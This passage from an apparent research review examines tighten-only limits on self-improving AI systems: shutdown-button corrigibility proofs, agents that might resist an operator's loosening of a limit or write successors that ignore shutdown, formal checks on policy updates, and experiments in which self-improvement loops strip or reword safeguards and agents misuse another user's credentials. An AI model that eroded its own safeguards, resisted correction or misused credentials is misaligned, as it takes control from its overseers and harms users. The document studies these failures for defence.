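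The theorem protects only what the utility function rewards, so it does not protect a limit that stands outside that function. It assumes that the agent starts out acting optimally for its goal, which an agent cannot do if a limit keeps it from the best action. Such an agent would choose a policy without the limit if it judged policies as the realistic agent does and could replace its own. The Gödel machine, an earlier design by Jürgen Schmidhuber that Everitt and colleagues discuss, rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. That test would also allow it to remove a limit that only lowered its expected utility.

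Writing the limit into the utility function solves this problem but creates another. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the designers got the original function wrong and tried to change it, a realistic agent would resist. An agent designed to update its function as it learns what people value would have a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. The mechanism that carries a good limit from one successor to the next would therefore also preserve a bad limit that the operator wants to change.

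### Accepting correction

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Their definition requires the system to tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. The system should also repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

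A tighten-only rule that binds only the system is compatible with all four, because the operator can still change any limit in either direction. But the rule does not make the system corrigible. It makes the ban on manipulation more important, because only the operator can legitimately loosen a limit. Yan's participants often approved overreaching actions when asked, so a system would not always need much skill to get approval.

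If the rule binds the operator too, it conflicts with the first part of the definition, and every mistaken limit becomes permanent. Suppose a typing error lowers the purchasing agent's ceiling to 8 dollars instead of 80. Nobody may raise it again. If 1 in 100 tightenings is a mistake, a system that tightens its limits 500 times will accumulate five permanent mistakes on average. The operator's only remedy would be to retire the system and start another with fresh limits. Soares and colleagues assume that programmers are very unlikely to specify a complicated goal perfectly at the first attempt, and there is little reason to expect programmers to specify limits any better.

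They then ask whether the right utility function could make an agent accept correction willingly, with a shutdown button as their test case. Let *U*_N be the agent's value for normal operation and *U*_S a function that rewards shutting down. The combined function is:

*U* = *U*_N if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*_S + *f* if somebody presses it

*f* = E[*U*_N | not pressed] − E[*U*_S | pressed]

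Here E means the expected value, given what the agent has done so far. The term *f* compensates the agent exactly for being shut down, so it expects the same total either way. It will shut down when somebody presses the button, and it will not give up anything to make a press more or less likely.

But the agent also has no reason to make its successors obey the button. Suppose it writes software for construction machines. Software that ignores the button is worth 100 by *U*_N, and software that obeys is worth 99 because it takes longer to write. If somebody presses the button, *U*_S gives 0 for machines that stop and −1,000,000 for machines that carry on. For the disobedient software, *f* is 100 + 1,000,000, which brings the total after a press back to 100. For the obedient software, *f* and the total are both 99, so the agent writes the disobedient software. Soares and colleagues prove that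 it will do so no matter how little time this saves or how much harm it causes.

The same calculation applies if an operator's control over a limit replaces the button. An agent compensated in this way for every change to its limits would have no motive to block the operator, but it also would not give up anything to make its successors respond to the operator. The designer would have to require that separately. Soares and colleagues mention that Armstrong's version of the method avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs.

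The compensated agent may also try to bring about its own correction. In another of their examples, it receives 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Its calculation includes only the cases where the button is unpressed, so it now expects 10. An agent compensated for changes to its limits might similarly provoke the operator into tightening them whenever things went badly.

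Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. They also ask how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its successors obedient, since an agent that did this without limit might waste its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A one-way rule does not raise this question, because it removes certain changes from the agent's options and gives the agent no goal to pursue.

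### Resisting a legitimate loosening

A system might also learn to protect its limits even from its operator. Suppose that during training it meets 1,000 attempts to loosen a limit, of which 990 come from attackers or its own errors and 10 from the operator. A system that resists all of them is right 99 percent of the time. If training gives little weight to the other 10, the system may learn to resist any loosening, whoever attempts it.

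The system could act on this tendency without breaking a tighten-only rule. If the operator raises the ceiling from $65 to $100, the system can lower it to $65 again in the next cycle. The rule permits both changes, even though the second undoes the operator's decision. A designer could prevent this by barring the system from reversing an operator's change for a set period, or until it has evidence that the operator had not seen. Either condition would limit the system's right to tighten.

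The evidence on this risk is indirect. Chu's agents sometimes extended a real refusal to allowed actions, which suggests that caution can spread beyond its cause, but Razzhigaev and colleagues saw no resistance to shutdown in the agent they followed. Neither study examined how a system responds when its operator relaxes a limit.

A system that learns to protect the number 65 has a reason to oppose the operator who changes it. If the system instead learns to protect the procedure by which only the operator can raise the number, it has no reason to oppose a genuine instruction. The second case is close to how Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility, as a form of trust in which the AI system is content to let people act and has no wish to influence what they decide.

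### Outside enforcement and imperfect reasoners

Supporters of one-way rules can reply that a limit enforced from outside an agent does not depend on its motives. The check in Dispach's configuration tool, for example, worked without changing what the agents attempted. Outside enforcement also makes the subset induction easier to satisfy, because successors do not have to inherit the rule when one unchanging program applies it to all of them.

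Soares and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for an agent more intelligent than its designers, which might find ways around barriers they thought were solid. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. This is a good reason to work on the agent's incentives as well, but a weaker reason to do without the barrier, because a designer who has tried to remove the incentive to resist may have failed without knowing it.

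A second reply is that present systems are not the ideal reasoners of these proofs. An agent built on a language model has no explicit utility function to preserve, does not compare all possible policies before it edits a prompt, and does not usually demand a proof before it accepts a change. An acceptance gate that relies on test results avoids the Löbian obstacle but lacks the certainty of a proof. In the LessWrong discussion of *Tiling Agents*, a contributor who defended this line of research conceded that its value for building safe AI was "neither obvious nor certain". Demski and colleagues say that theorems of this kind have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice.

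This reply weakens the argument about goals and limits less than it weakens the theorems. An agent needs foresight to prefer a successor without a limit, but the loop that Wang and colleagues describe keeps whatever raises performance, so it could drop the limit without foresight.

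## Whether a machine can tell a tightening from a loosening

A tighten-only rule needs a test that determines whether a proposed change tightens or loosens a constraint. If the constraint is a single number, the test compares the old and new values, once the designer has recorded which direction is stricter.

The comparison can still give the wrong answer if the measure behind the number changes. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that fine-tunes models on records of agents' work. Before training, an AI judge scores the training set's diversity from 0 to 1, and the platform rejects sets that score too low. The judge is instructed to reward sets that cover many tasks and mark down sets that a few tasks dominate. The researchers tested 172 combinations of judge model, prompt wording and data, running each ten times. In the setting the platform used, the judge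 ignored imbalance completely. The platform's operators had assumed the check worked because it always returned a score.

Suppose the minimum score is 0.70 and a self-improving system replaces a sound judge with one that overlooks imbalance. A training set dominated by two tasks used to score 0.50 and now scores 0.80. Comparing thresholds would not reveal this change. The system could even raise the minimum to 0.75, which would count as a tightening, and the lopsided set would still pass. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the judge as part of the limit. Any change to the judge would then go to the operator, or the new judge would have to pass a test on pairs of training sets that differ only in balance. According to *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, two tests that take a handful of model calls each would have caught the fault.

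### Comparing policies condition by condition

Most limits have several parts, and *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* describes a guard for physical devices, Edge SkillGuard, that can compare policies combining several conditions. An agent may rewrite its own instructions for using a door lock, but a separate program that the agent cannot edit decides whether to allow a request to unlock the door. That program checks which agent sent the request and the home's records, and it ignores any claims in the message.

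The table gives the full front-door policy. A "lease" here is a temporary permission from the home's root agent, which manages permissions.

| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| Guard 1 | The root agent issued the lease |
| Guard 2 | The lease belongs to the agent that sent the request |
| Guard 3 | The lease covers unlocking the front door |
| Guard 4 | The lease matches the current version of the home's records |
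| Guard 5 | The evidence that a resident is present comes from a phone, a camera or a button |
| Guard 6 | That evidence is less than 30 seconds old |
| Deny condition | The home is in vacation or lockdown mode |

An automated update must imply the old policy. If Π is the old policy, Π′ the new one, *s* the sender and *X* the state of the home, this means:

for every *s* and *X*: Π′(*s*, *X*) ⇒ Π(*s*, *X*)

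For each old guard, Edge SkillGuard looks for a new guard on the same item that is at least as strict, rather than trying out every state of the home. A new list of allowed values must lie inside the old one, and a new list of forbidden values must contain everything on the old one. A time window must be longer than zero and no longer than before. Most other conditions must stay the same. Each old deny condition must also imply a new one, so the list of blocked modes can grow but not shrink.

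These comparisons prove the implication. Suppose the new policy admits a request. Then every new guard holds, and since each old guard follows from a new one, every old guard holds too. No new deny condition matches, and since a match with an old one would imply a match with a new one, no old deny condition matches either. So the old policy would also have admitted the request.

The system can cut the time window from 30 seconds to 20 seconds without asking the owner, because evidence less than 20 seconds old is also less than 30 seconds old. Extending the window to 60 seconds would admit evidence 45 seconds old, so that change goes to the owner. Replacing "button" with "keypad" also goes to the owner. The new list rejects button presses but accepts keypad entries, which the old list rejected, so neither policy contains the other. The subset definition treats this change as a loosening because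 it permits something new, although in everyday terms it is neither tighter nor looser. The system could remove "button" on its own and ask the owner only about adding "keypad".

The check sometimes sends the owner a change that is actually a tightening. The policy for switching off a siren requires that the alarm status not be "triggered" or "tamper". Requiring the status to equal "quiet" would be stricter, but the published rules have no way to compare an "equals" guard with a "not on the list" guard, so the owner would have to review the change. This takes some time but does not let a loosening through.

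To test the check, the researchers asked six configurations of four open-weight models to update the front-door policy in four ways, two stricter and two looser. One looser update extended the time window to 120 seconds and accepted new sources of evidence. The other dropped the version check on the lease and the ban on unlocking in vacation mode. The models complied every time, and the check accepted all 12 tightenings and blocked all 12 loosenings.

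The 12 loosenings came from two requests about one door. Even if they were 12 independent trials, catching all 12 would be compatible with a check that missed about one loosening in five. But the check is a fixed procedure, so the proof is better evidence than the count, provided the code implements the procedure correctly. The researchers also generated 140 loosenings of the same policy by deleting or weakening conditions, and the check rejected them all. The researchers asked the models for loosenings, so the experiment does not show how often a self-improving system would propose one.

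The same six configurations also translated written rules into policies for five actions, including opening a garage entrance and switching off a camera's recording. Of the 30 policies, 28 passed an initial check. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the other two, which lacked a required lease guard, and corrected them after receiving the error message. All 30 final policies were equivalent to the researchers' own versions. With only 30 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the first-time success rate runs from about 79 to 98 percent. The models had a list of valid field names, so they might do worse with loosely written rules.

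### A tightening that locks everyone out

Edge SkillGuard counts a time window of a thousandth of a second as a tightening because it is longer than zero and shorter than 30 seconds. In the researchers' tests, a typical decision alone took about that long, so the evidence would have to arrive almost at the instant of the request, and the door would in effect stop opening for the people who live there.

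One of Edge SkillGuard's checks could prevent this. When a model first compiles a policy, the gate confirms that the policy admits a reference case, a request that ought to succeed. In the standard accepted request for the front door, the evidence of presence is 5 seconds old, so if that request were the reference case, the gate would reject any window of 5 seconds or less. However, *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* lists this check only for the first compilation. For later updates it lists only two checks, that the policy is well formed and that the change is a tightening, so the design as described would apply the useless window automatically.

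Running the reference check on updates too would be simple. If *R* is a set of requests that must always succeed, each update would have to satisfy:

*R* ⊆ *A′* ⊆ *A*

A single reference case prevents only the worst failures. A 6-second window would pass, although it would shut out a resident who takes 10 seconds to reach the door. More cases give better protection, but the system cannot withdraw any permission in *R*, even with good evidence of a new danger.

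### Rules that interact

Comparing conditions one at a time can mislead when a change to one rule offsets a change to another. Suppose the purchasing agent may make payments of up to 100 dollars. A revision raises the limit to 120 but adds a ban on payments above 90. The first rule is looser, but the policy as a whole is stricter.

Progent, Shi and colleagues' permission system, handles such cases by comparing whole policies. It permits a tool call if no "forbid" rule matches the call and at least one "allow" rule does. Progent turns the old and new policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula. The solver looks for a call that the new policy permits and the old one forbids. If it proves that none exists, the update takes effect without approval. *The Same Zero* (2026), which sorts defences for AI agents by what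 supports their guarantees, classes this defence as backed by a theorem.

Shi and colleagues describe the test in two ways, which can treat a swap such as "button" for "keypad" differently. Their overview defines an expansion as an update that makes the permitted set strictly larger, so the swap might count as a narrowing and need no approval. Their formal definition and algorithm require approval whenever the new policy permits anything that the old one did not, which includes the swap.

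Progent compares single calls, but whether an action breaks a rule can depend on what the agent did earlier. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an outside email that violates a policy only because of the data the agent has already read. Suppose an agent may search customer records, but may not email outsiders once it has read private data. A revision limits its searches to public records. Each search now reveals less, but the agent may now email an outsider after searching, which was previously forbidden. This change may be harmless, but a check on single actions would not detect it.

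*Agenra* (2026) is a language for permissions that depend on earlier actions, with a checker that compares sequences of actions. In one test, a revision meant to widen a policy raised the number of permitted sequences of up to two actions from 11 to 15, but blocked one of the original 11. Reordering a policy's rules can also change what it permits. Of the 51 revisions tested, 30 blocked something that the old policy had permitted. Twenty-four of the 51 put the same four rules in every possible order, and the other 27 can't account for all 30, so at least three reorderings must have blocked something.

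Some limits on sequences remain easy to compare. *Agenra* also covers Dyad, a software project that raised a quota of free messages from five to ten. If there are two chats to choose from, the old quota permits 63 sequences of messages, counting the empty one, and the new quota permits 2,047, including the original 63. Lowering the quota back to five would therefore be a tightening.

All these comparisons rely on accurate descriptions of the tools. In another of the Agenra tests, a tool did more than its registered description covered, and the monitor let through an undeclared deletion. Comparing the policies would not have revealed the problem, because the fault was in the description.

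### Duties to act

The subset test treats every limit as a prohibition, so it accepts a change that leaves an agent unable to perform a duty, such as sending the weekly spending report. A new prohibition can also conflict with a duty in less obvious ways. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes Antahkarana, openly available software for running self-improving agents. When an Antahkarana agent forgets a fact, it must also delete every record derived from it. Suppose such an agent has used a customer's address to build a mailing list, and then bars itself from changing mailing lists. If the customer later asks the agent to delete the address, it cannot remove the address from the mailing list.

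A designer can rank duties by strictness by comparing whole courses of behaviour instead of single actions. A duty to delete data within 7 days is stricter than a duty to delete it within 30, because any behaviour that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Prohibitions can be compared in the same way, but a new prohibition can leave no course of behaviour that satisfies every limit. Such a change still passes the subset test, because the empty set is a subset of every set, but the agent will then have to break at least one limit. The designer therefore needs a second test to confirm that the agent can still satisfy every limit after the change.

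### Rules in ordinary language

Many agents receive their limits as ordinary sentences, which do not define an exact set of permitted actions. For example, "do not contact people the user does not know" and "do not contact people outside the company" may each permit actions that the other forbids, and how many depends on who counts as known.

One approach is to translate the sentences into formal rules and compare those. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that existing systems usually have a language model do the translation and do not validate the result. Checks that the formal rules match the sentences are also only probabilistic. Stricter formats for the sentences or the rules might make these checks reliable enough, but that remains an open question. Edge SkillGuard's language, which has only seven operators, is one attempt at a stricter format.

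A rule's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same, as "100 dollars per purchase" did when a successor began to count deliveries as purchases. In *PolicyBank* (2026), an agent works under a written policy and is designed to revise its interpretation as it receives corrections, which can be useful when the policy is vague. Comparing the interpretations would mean comparing more sentences, and if a language model misjudged a single loosening, it would break the inductive argument that each version permits only a subset of what the previous one permitted.

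### Limits that are programs

In the most general case, the limit is itself a program, such as an acceptance gate that the system can rewrite. No procedure can always tell whether a rewritten gate is a tightening. Suppose the old gate rejects a certain change, *c*. The new gate treats every other change the same way, but when it receives *c*, it runs another program, *M*, and accepts *c* if *M* finishes. The new gate permits something new only if *M* finishes. A procedure that always classified such gates correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

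Rice's theorem generalizes this point. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide it correctly for all programs. "Permits nothing that the old gate forbade" is such a property as long as the old gate forbids something.

The proof in *The Self-Improvement Problem* uses a proposal whose behaviour depends on the gate's verdict on it. A similar construction defeats a check that classifies changes as tightenings or loosenings. A proposed limit could run a copy of the check on itself and permit something new only if the check classified the limit as a tightening, so either verdict would be wrong.

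Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. Let *P* be a property of programs, and let Φ be a fixed procedure that turns each program into its successor. Under the extended theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program *x*, whether *x* and Φ(*x*) either both have *P* or both lack it. The theorem assumes that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike, which leaves out many systems that edit their own code. It also assumes that Φ turns at least one program with *P* into one without it, and that a program that never answers any input lacks *P* both before and after the change.

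The proof works, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from it, that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe after its next change. The paper's own example contradicts this. The property is answering every input, and Φ produces a successor that answers at most one input, zero. Every successor therefore lacks the property, so the correct prediction for a program known to have it is always that it will lose it. In this example, no algorithm can decide whether the program has the property in the first place.

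The stronger conclusion does hold for some other procedures. Suppose the parent program's answer to input zero is the number of a second program. On each input *y*, the successor runs the second program for *y* steps. If the second program has finished by then, the successor gives no answer. Otherwise, it answers as the parent did. Even if the parent answers every input, predicting whether the successor will too means determining whether the second program ever finishes.

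Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that nobody can certify in advance that a system will stay safe unless the system has stopped changing its behaviour. But the theorem does not apply to procedures that never destroy the property. An agent that only ever lowers its spending ceiling changes its behaviour each time, yet the subset induction still shows that it will never make a purchase above the original ceiling. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a general check after letting a system rewrite its limits freely, but it does not rule out restricting the system to changes that a simple check can verify.

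### Adding a gate instead of rewriting one

A designer can avoid comparing programs by letting the system add gates but not replace them. If the old gate permits the set *A* of changes, the added gate permits the set *B*, and every change must pass both, the system can make only the changes in *A* ∩ *B*. That set lies inside *A* no matter what program the added gate runs, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

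The drawback is that gates accumulate, and the system cannot simplify or repair an old one without the operator. The accumulation would hardly matter for Edge SkillGuard, which evaluates the front-door policy in about 14 millionths of a second. A thousand such layers would take about 14 milliseconds, whereas a thousand AI judges would be slow and expensive.

The layers also have to combine correctly. Progent lets an organisation set a fixed policy that applies before the one for the current task, and Shi and colleagues state that the combination permits only what the fixed policy permits. But their algorithm guarantees only that calls the fixed policy explicitly forbids stay forbidden. If no rule in the fixed policy matches a call, the task policy decides and may allow it.

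### Comparing behaviour with a reference gate

If the system does replace a gate, the operator can keep a trusted version as a reference and run both on the same proposed changes. The new gate fails if it accepts anything the reference rejects. The reference sets a "semantic floor", a minimum strictness that depends on what a gate does rather than how its rules are worded. The method works even for AI judges and for rules in ordinary language. It would have exposed the judge that ignored imbalance if the test cases had included imbalanced training sets that the reference rejected.

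Suppose the operator picks 300 cases at random from those the reference rejects, and the new gate rejects all of them. The operator can then be 95 percent confident that the new gate would accept fewer than 1 in 100 such cases. But that confidence does not extend to new kinds of proposals, which a self-improving system may keep producing. Similarly, Chen and colleagues rank tests below formal proofs because passing a test does not rule out errors that the test does not cover, and because they expect systems to game any fixed benchmark eventually.

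### Checking the same rules at every release

Soni proposes a method called falsifiable release gates. Before adding a capability, the developer writes tests that it must pass, and each new version must also pass all the earlier tests. Certain rules, called standing invariants, must hold in every version, including a rule that the system's policy can only be tightened.

Antahkarana can propose changes only to policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, so software can check whether a change tightens or loosens a rule without relying on the proposer's description. In a demonstration, the system lowered from 0.80 to 0.59 the risk score at which it notifies a person. More actions would trigger a notification, so the change took effect automatically after passing the other tests.

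Soni checks some invariants exhaustively, using a checker that visits every state a simplified model of the software can reach. The model of how actions obtain permission has 291 states, and no action can go ahead without a valid permission in any of them. To show that the checker can detect failures, Soni also runs it on deliberately broken models. In one, an action could bypass the permission step, and the checker found a four-step route to that failure. Soni reports that the original invariants held in each of six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563.

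The exhaustive check does not appear to cover the tighten-only rule. A summary table lists all six core invariants as covered by the 291-state model, but the text describes checks of only three: the permission step, the single use of each permission, and whether an agent stops acting when its supervisor pauses or stops it. The three broken models correspond to the same three invariants. The tighten-only rule seems to depend on separate mechanisms and ordinary tests.

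One of those mechanisms is a gate said to learn without loosening. It adjusts its thresholds in response to feedback, but a clamp blocks any change that would loosen them. On three held-out sets of cases, the share it wrongly let pass fell from 50, 58 and 67 percent to zero, with no false alarms before or after. This suggests that the risk scores separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. In that case, the gate can tighten its thresholds without causing false alarms and never has to loosen them. The test does not show what the gate would do if the scores overlapped and a chance error left a threshold too strict.

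Soni acknowledges that all the results come from the project's own tests and that the models leave out the learned component that produces the risk scores. The tighten-only rule therefore protects the threshold but not the scores compared with it. If retraining halved the scores, an action that used to score 0.80 would score 0.40, and the system would no longer notify anyone about it, even with the stricter threshold of 0.59.

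## Whether self-improving systems lose safeguards when nothing forbids it

A tighten-only rule is worth having only if self-improving systems would otherwise lose safeguards. There is evidence that acceptance gates often fail to prevent this loss, even though a change that made the system harmful ought to fail a gate's tests. The most detailed evidence comes from *Masked Erosion*, in which So, Liu and Long ran 411 self-improvement loops under ten acceptance rules. Only one of those rules made any safeguard text off limits to the system. Some safeguards were lost by chance, because test results vary from run to run, and others were lost because removing them actually improved performance.

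### Four overlapping safeguards

Some of the loops used AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps in which an AI agent runs errands for a user. The agent works from notes that contain login details. In the trap tasks, the note for the app it needs, such as Gmail or Venmo, holds another user's working credentials, which the task never requires. The harm is using those credentials or changing that user's account, and software detects it from the record of the agent's calls, without an AI judge. The starting harness has four safeguards:

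| Safeguard | What it does | Misuse when it is the only one left |
|---|---|---|
| Owner labels | Put the owner's name on every note | 0% |
| Matching rule | Allows a noted credential only if it matches the user's own | 0.8% |
| General rule | Allows only the user's own credentials and accounts | 16.7% |
| Account check | Requires the agent to confirm, after logging in, whose account it is in | 41.7% |

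DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study, misused credentials in 69.2 percent of runs on trap tasks with none of the four safeguards, and in 0 percent with all of them.

The other environment, OpsSim, simulates an operations team that clears stale cache and lock entries. In its trap tasks, a shortcut suggested in the notes would also delete an entry still in use. Under its four safeguards, the agent must stay within the scope of the ticket, ask the owner before deleting anything, use administrator rights only after a permission error, and do a dry run before any deletion that covers several entries. For DeepSeek, asking the owner is the only safeguard that is enough by itself.

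The researchers measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations of safeguards in each environment, then ran 411 loops in which the harness could change, usually over eight generations. In 393 of the loops, a program picked one of the remaining safeguards at random each generation and proposed deleting it, and the gate accepted or rejected the deletion. In the other 18, DeepSeek rewrote the harness freely, with instructions to make it cheaper to run.

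### Why a gate misses the loss of a spare safeguard

A harness counts as protected in the study if its harm rate is at most 5 percent. Its redundancy margin is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would push harm above that level:

m(*T*) = min { |*T* \ *T′*| : *T′* ⊆ *T*, h(*T′*) > 0.05 }

Here *T* is the current set of safeguards, *T′* is what remains after some deletions, |*T* \ *T′*| is the number deleted, and h is the harm rate. In AppWorld, the starting margin is 2. DeepSeek stays protected after losing any one safeguard, but if it loses both the owner labels and the matching rule, the remaining two let through 5.8 percent, just above the limit. The software also counted the account check as misuse when the agent had logged in to the wrong account. Had it not done so, the margin would be 3.

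Deleting the owner labels while the other three safeguards remain raises misuse from 0 to 0.8 percent. The gate compares the old and new harness on a batch of 40 tasks, but only about four contain a trap, so the gate will almost certainly find no difference in harm. The researchers call such a deletion masked. Across deletions that left the harness protected, the new version caused harm in 1.6 percent of trap tasks where the old one had not, compared with 42.2 percent for deletions that left it unprotected. A batch with four trap tasks would reveal harm at the 1.6 percent rate only about 6 percent of the time.

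A bigger safety test helps only to a limited extent. A gate would need to run both versions on about 200 trap tasks to catch an increase of 0.8 percentage points four times in five. Even then, the test would not measure the new harness's loss of protection against a second failure, because the harness as it stands is almost as safe as the old one. A semantic floor, which compares a revised gate with a trusted reference, can miss the loss for the same reason.

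### Safeguards lost by chance

The simplest gate in the study keeps a change if the new harness solves more of the 40 tasks than the old one. In AppWorld, removing a safeguard made little difference to how many tasks DeepSeek solved, so the gate accepted or rejected deletions almost at random. It accepted 48 percent of those proposed. At that rate, eight proposals are enough to remove nearly all the safeguards. Five of the six harnesses ended up unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left.

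To estimate how much of this was noise, the researchers calculated how often the gate would accept a change that did nothing. It would do so 36 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for masked deletions. They attribute most of the acceptances to noise and the rest to small gains on the batch. Those gains did not carry over to fresh tasks. The final harnesses, which had lost safeguards, solved 35.8 percent of these tasks, compared with 40 percent for the original.

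The researchers call this process drift, a term from population genetics for changes that spread by chance. It is unrelated to the drift in an agent's behaviour that RiskGate measures.

A stricter gate, which uses McNemar's test, prevents most of this loss. The test counts only the tasks that one version solved and the other did not, and the gate accepts a change if the new version's lead would arise by chance no more than 5 percent of the time. A lead of five tasks to none would pass, because the probability of five such results in a row is 1 in 32. A lead of five to three would fail. The stricter gate accepted 4 percent of the proposed deletions, and none of its six harnesses lost protection.

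The stricter gate also rejects most small improvements. It accepted a change that truly raised success by 7.5 percentage points 8 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the simple gate. The risk of losing protection also grows over time, because each generation is another chance for the gate to accept a change by mistake. The researchers calculated that, if acceptance rates stay the same, a harness would have a 19 percent chance of being unprotected after 64 generations and 77 percent after 200.

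### Safeguards lost for a real gain

A significance test does not prevent the loss of a safeguard when removing it really does improve performance, a case the researchers call selection. They produced it in OpsSim by allowing the agent only three steps per ticket, one of which is used up if it asks the owner. DeepSeek completed 30 percent of the ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100 percent with none. For three of the models tested, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was enough by itself, yet the stricter gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to remove it while the other safeguards were still in place. The three models had six harnesses each, of which four, three and six lost protection.

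To vary the cost of the safeguard, the researchers allowed a fourth step, at which the safeguards cost DeepSeek nothing, and then had the owner fail to reply on a fixed share of the tickets. They also varied the size of the test batch. The table gives the number of harnesses, out of six, that lost protection under the stricter gate:

| Ordinary tickets lost to the safeguard | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
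|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | not tested | 0 | not tested |
| 3% | not tested | 0 | 5 |
| 8% | not tested | 1 | 5 |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | not tested |
| 32% | not tested | 4 | not tested |

When the rule about asking the owner made the agent fail 15 percent of tickets, all six harnesses stayed protected with batches of 20 tickets, and all six lost their protection with batches of 40. Larger batches make the gate more likely to accept the rule's removal. Removing the rule lets the agent complete tickets that it would otherwise fail and causes no new failures, so the gate accepts the removal once a batch contains at least five such tickets. If each ticket has a 15 percent chance of being one, this happens in about 17 percent of 20-ticket batches and about 74 percent of 40-ticket batches.

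Here, a larger test batch made losing the safeguard more likely, although designers usually regard a larger batch as the more careful choice. This happened because the gate correctly measured that the agent completed more tickets without the safeguard, but the score left out the harm the safeguard was there to prevent.

The 120-task results are less reliable. The researchers had only 60 tasks of each kind, so these batches contained repeats, and counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances. The 20-task and 40-task batches had no repeats, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the 120-task results. The researchers had also predicted this direction before running the loops, calculating that half the harnesses would lose protection when keeping it carried a penalty of about 20 percent with 20-task batches, 9 percent with 40 and 3 percent with 120.

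When DeepSeek rewrote the harness freely, it seldom deleted safeguards and more often weakened their wording. One proposal told the agent to check the account after login only if it was already unsure who owned the note. With that version as the only safeguard, misuse was 63 percent, compared with 38 percent for the original wording. The gates accepted ten changes to safety text in these loops, and seven of them relaxed a check. On fresh tasks, the ten changes raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 16.3), so their acceptance, too, was probably due to selection rather than chance.

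### The same harness under a weaker model

Losing a safety margin can do little harm until something else changes, such as the model. In one AppWorld loop, the gate also rejected any change that caused new harm on a trap task in its batch. It still accepted the deletion of three of the four safeguards, leaving only the matching rule. The resulting harness misused credentials in 2.5 percent of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5 percent with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. The weaker model did not misuse credentials at all when all four safeguards were in place.

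The weaker model relied mostly on the owner labels. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the harness had kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the labels alone, and in 89 of 200 without them. The matching rule was a good substitute for the labels for DeepSeek but not for the weaker model, so when the loop deleted the labels, it removed the safeguard that the weaker model needed.

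An operator might create this situation by moving an agent to a cheaper model, or a vendor might by updating the model behind it. The study does not estimate how often that happens. Two stronger models misused credentials in at most 5 percent of runs with the same harness, so the risk seems to come from moving to a weaker model. Qwen3-30B completed only about 5 percent of the ordinary AppWorld tasks, and few operators would choose it for this work.

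The next table compares five gates on AppWorld. The researchers ran six loops per gate with DeepSeek, starting from a margin of 2, then tried the final harnesses with Qwen3-30B.

| Gate | Harnesses left unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| More tasks solved, and no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
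| More tasks solved, and a 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| More tasks solved, and a test of each safeguard's removal | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The 120-run audit kept every harness protected under DeepSeek, but five of the six ended with a margin of 1. In a version of OpsSim where only one safeguard blocked each kind of trap, the same audit rejected all 23 deletions that the simple gate had accepted. An audit of this kind can therefore detect the loss of a safeguard only when no other safeguard blocks the same kind of trap.

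The margin is a rough measure because it counts safeguards as if they were interchangeable, and results with the weaker model showed that they are not. The average harm after one random safeguard fails better predicted how the final harnesses ranked under Qwen3-30B (a rank correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.65 for the margin), but measuring it takes far more runs than a gate's batch contains.

### Freezing the text or testing each removal

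The researchers tried two ways of preserving the spare safeguards. The first froze the safety text by restoring the previous version's wording before every test. In four loops where DeepSeek could rewrite everything else, the final harnesses solved an average of 72.5 percent of fresh ordinary tasks, compared with 40 percent for the original harness. This was the highest average for any gate tried in the free-rewriting loops. The final harnesses caused no harm with DeepSeek and misused credentials in 1.9 percent of runs with Qwen3-30B. At least in this environment, the system could improve a good deal without changing its safeguards.

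Freezing also sacrificed little performance when the designer knew which safeguard mattered. In the three-step version of OpsSim, the researchers froze only the rule about asking the owner. All six harnesses stayed protected while the loops deleted the burdensome safeguards around it, and the agent still completed 95 percent of the ordinary tickets.

But an agent's behavior can still change when the wording of its rules is frozen. One of the four AppWorld harnesses gained a tip, outside the frozen text, that discouraged extra account checks. The researchers found a similar problem when they ran GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, three times with task success as the only score. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the notes template to tell the agent to log in with whatever credentials were stored there. DeepSeek still followed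 the rules. Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one of these harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none in 80 runs with the original. These cases show that the problem can occur, but they are too few to estimate how often.

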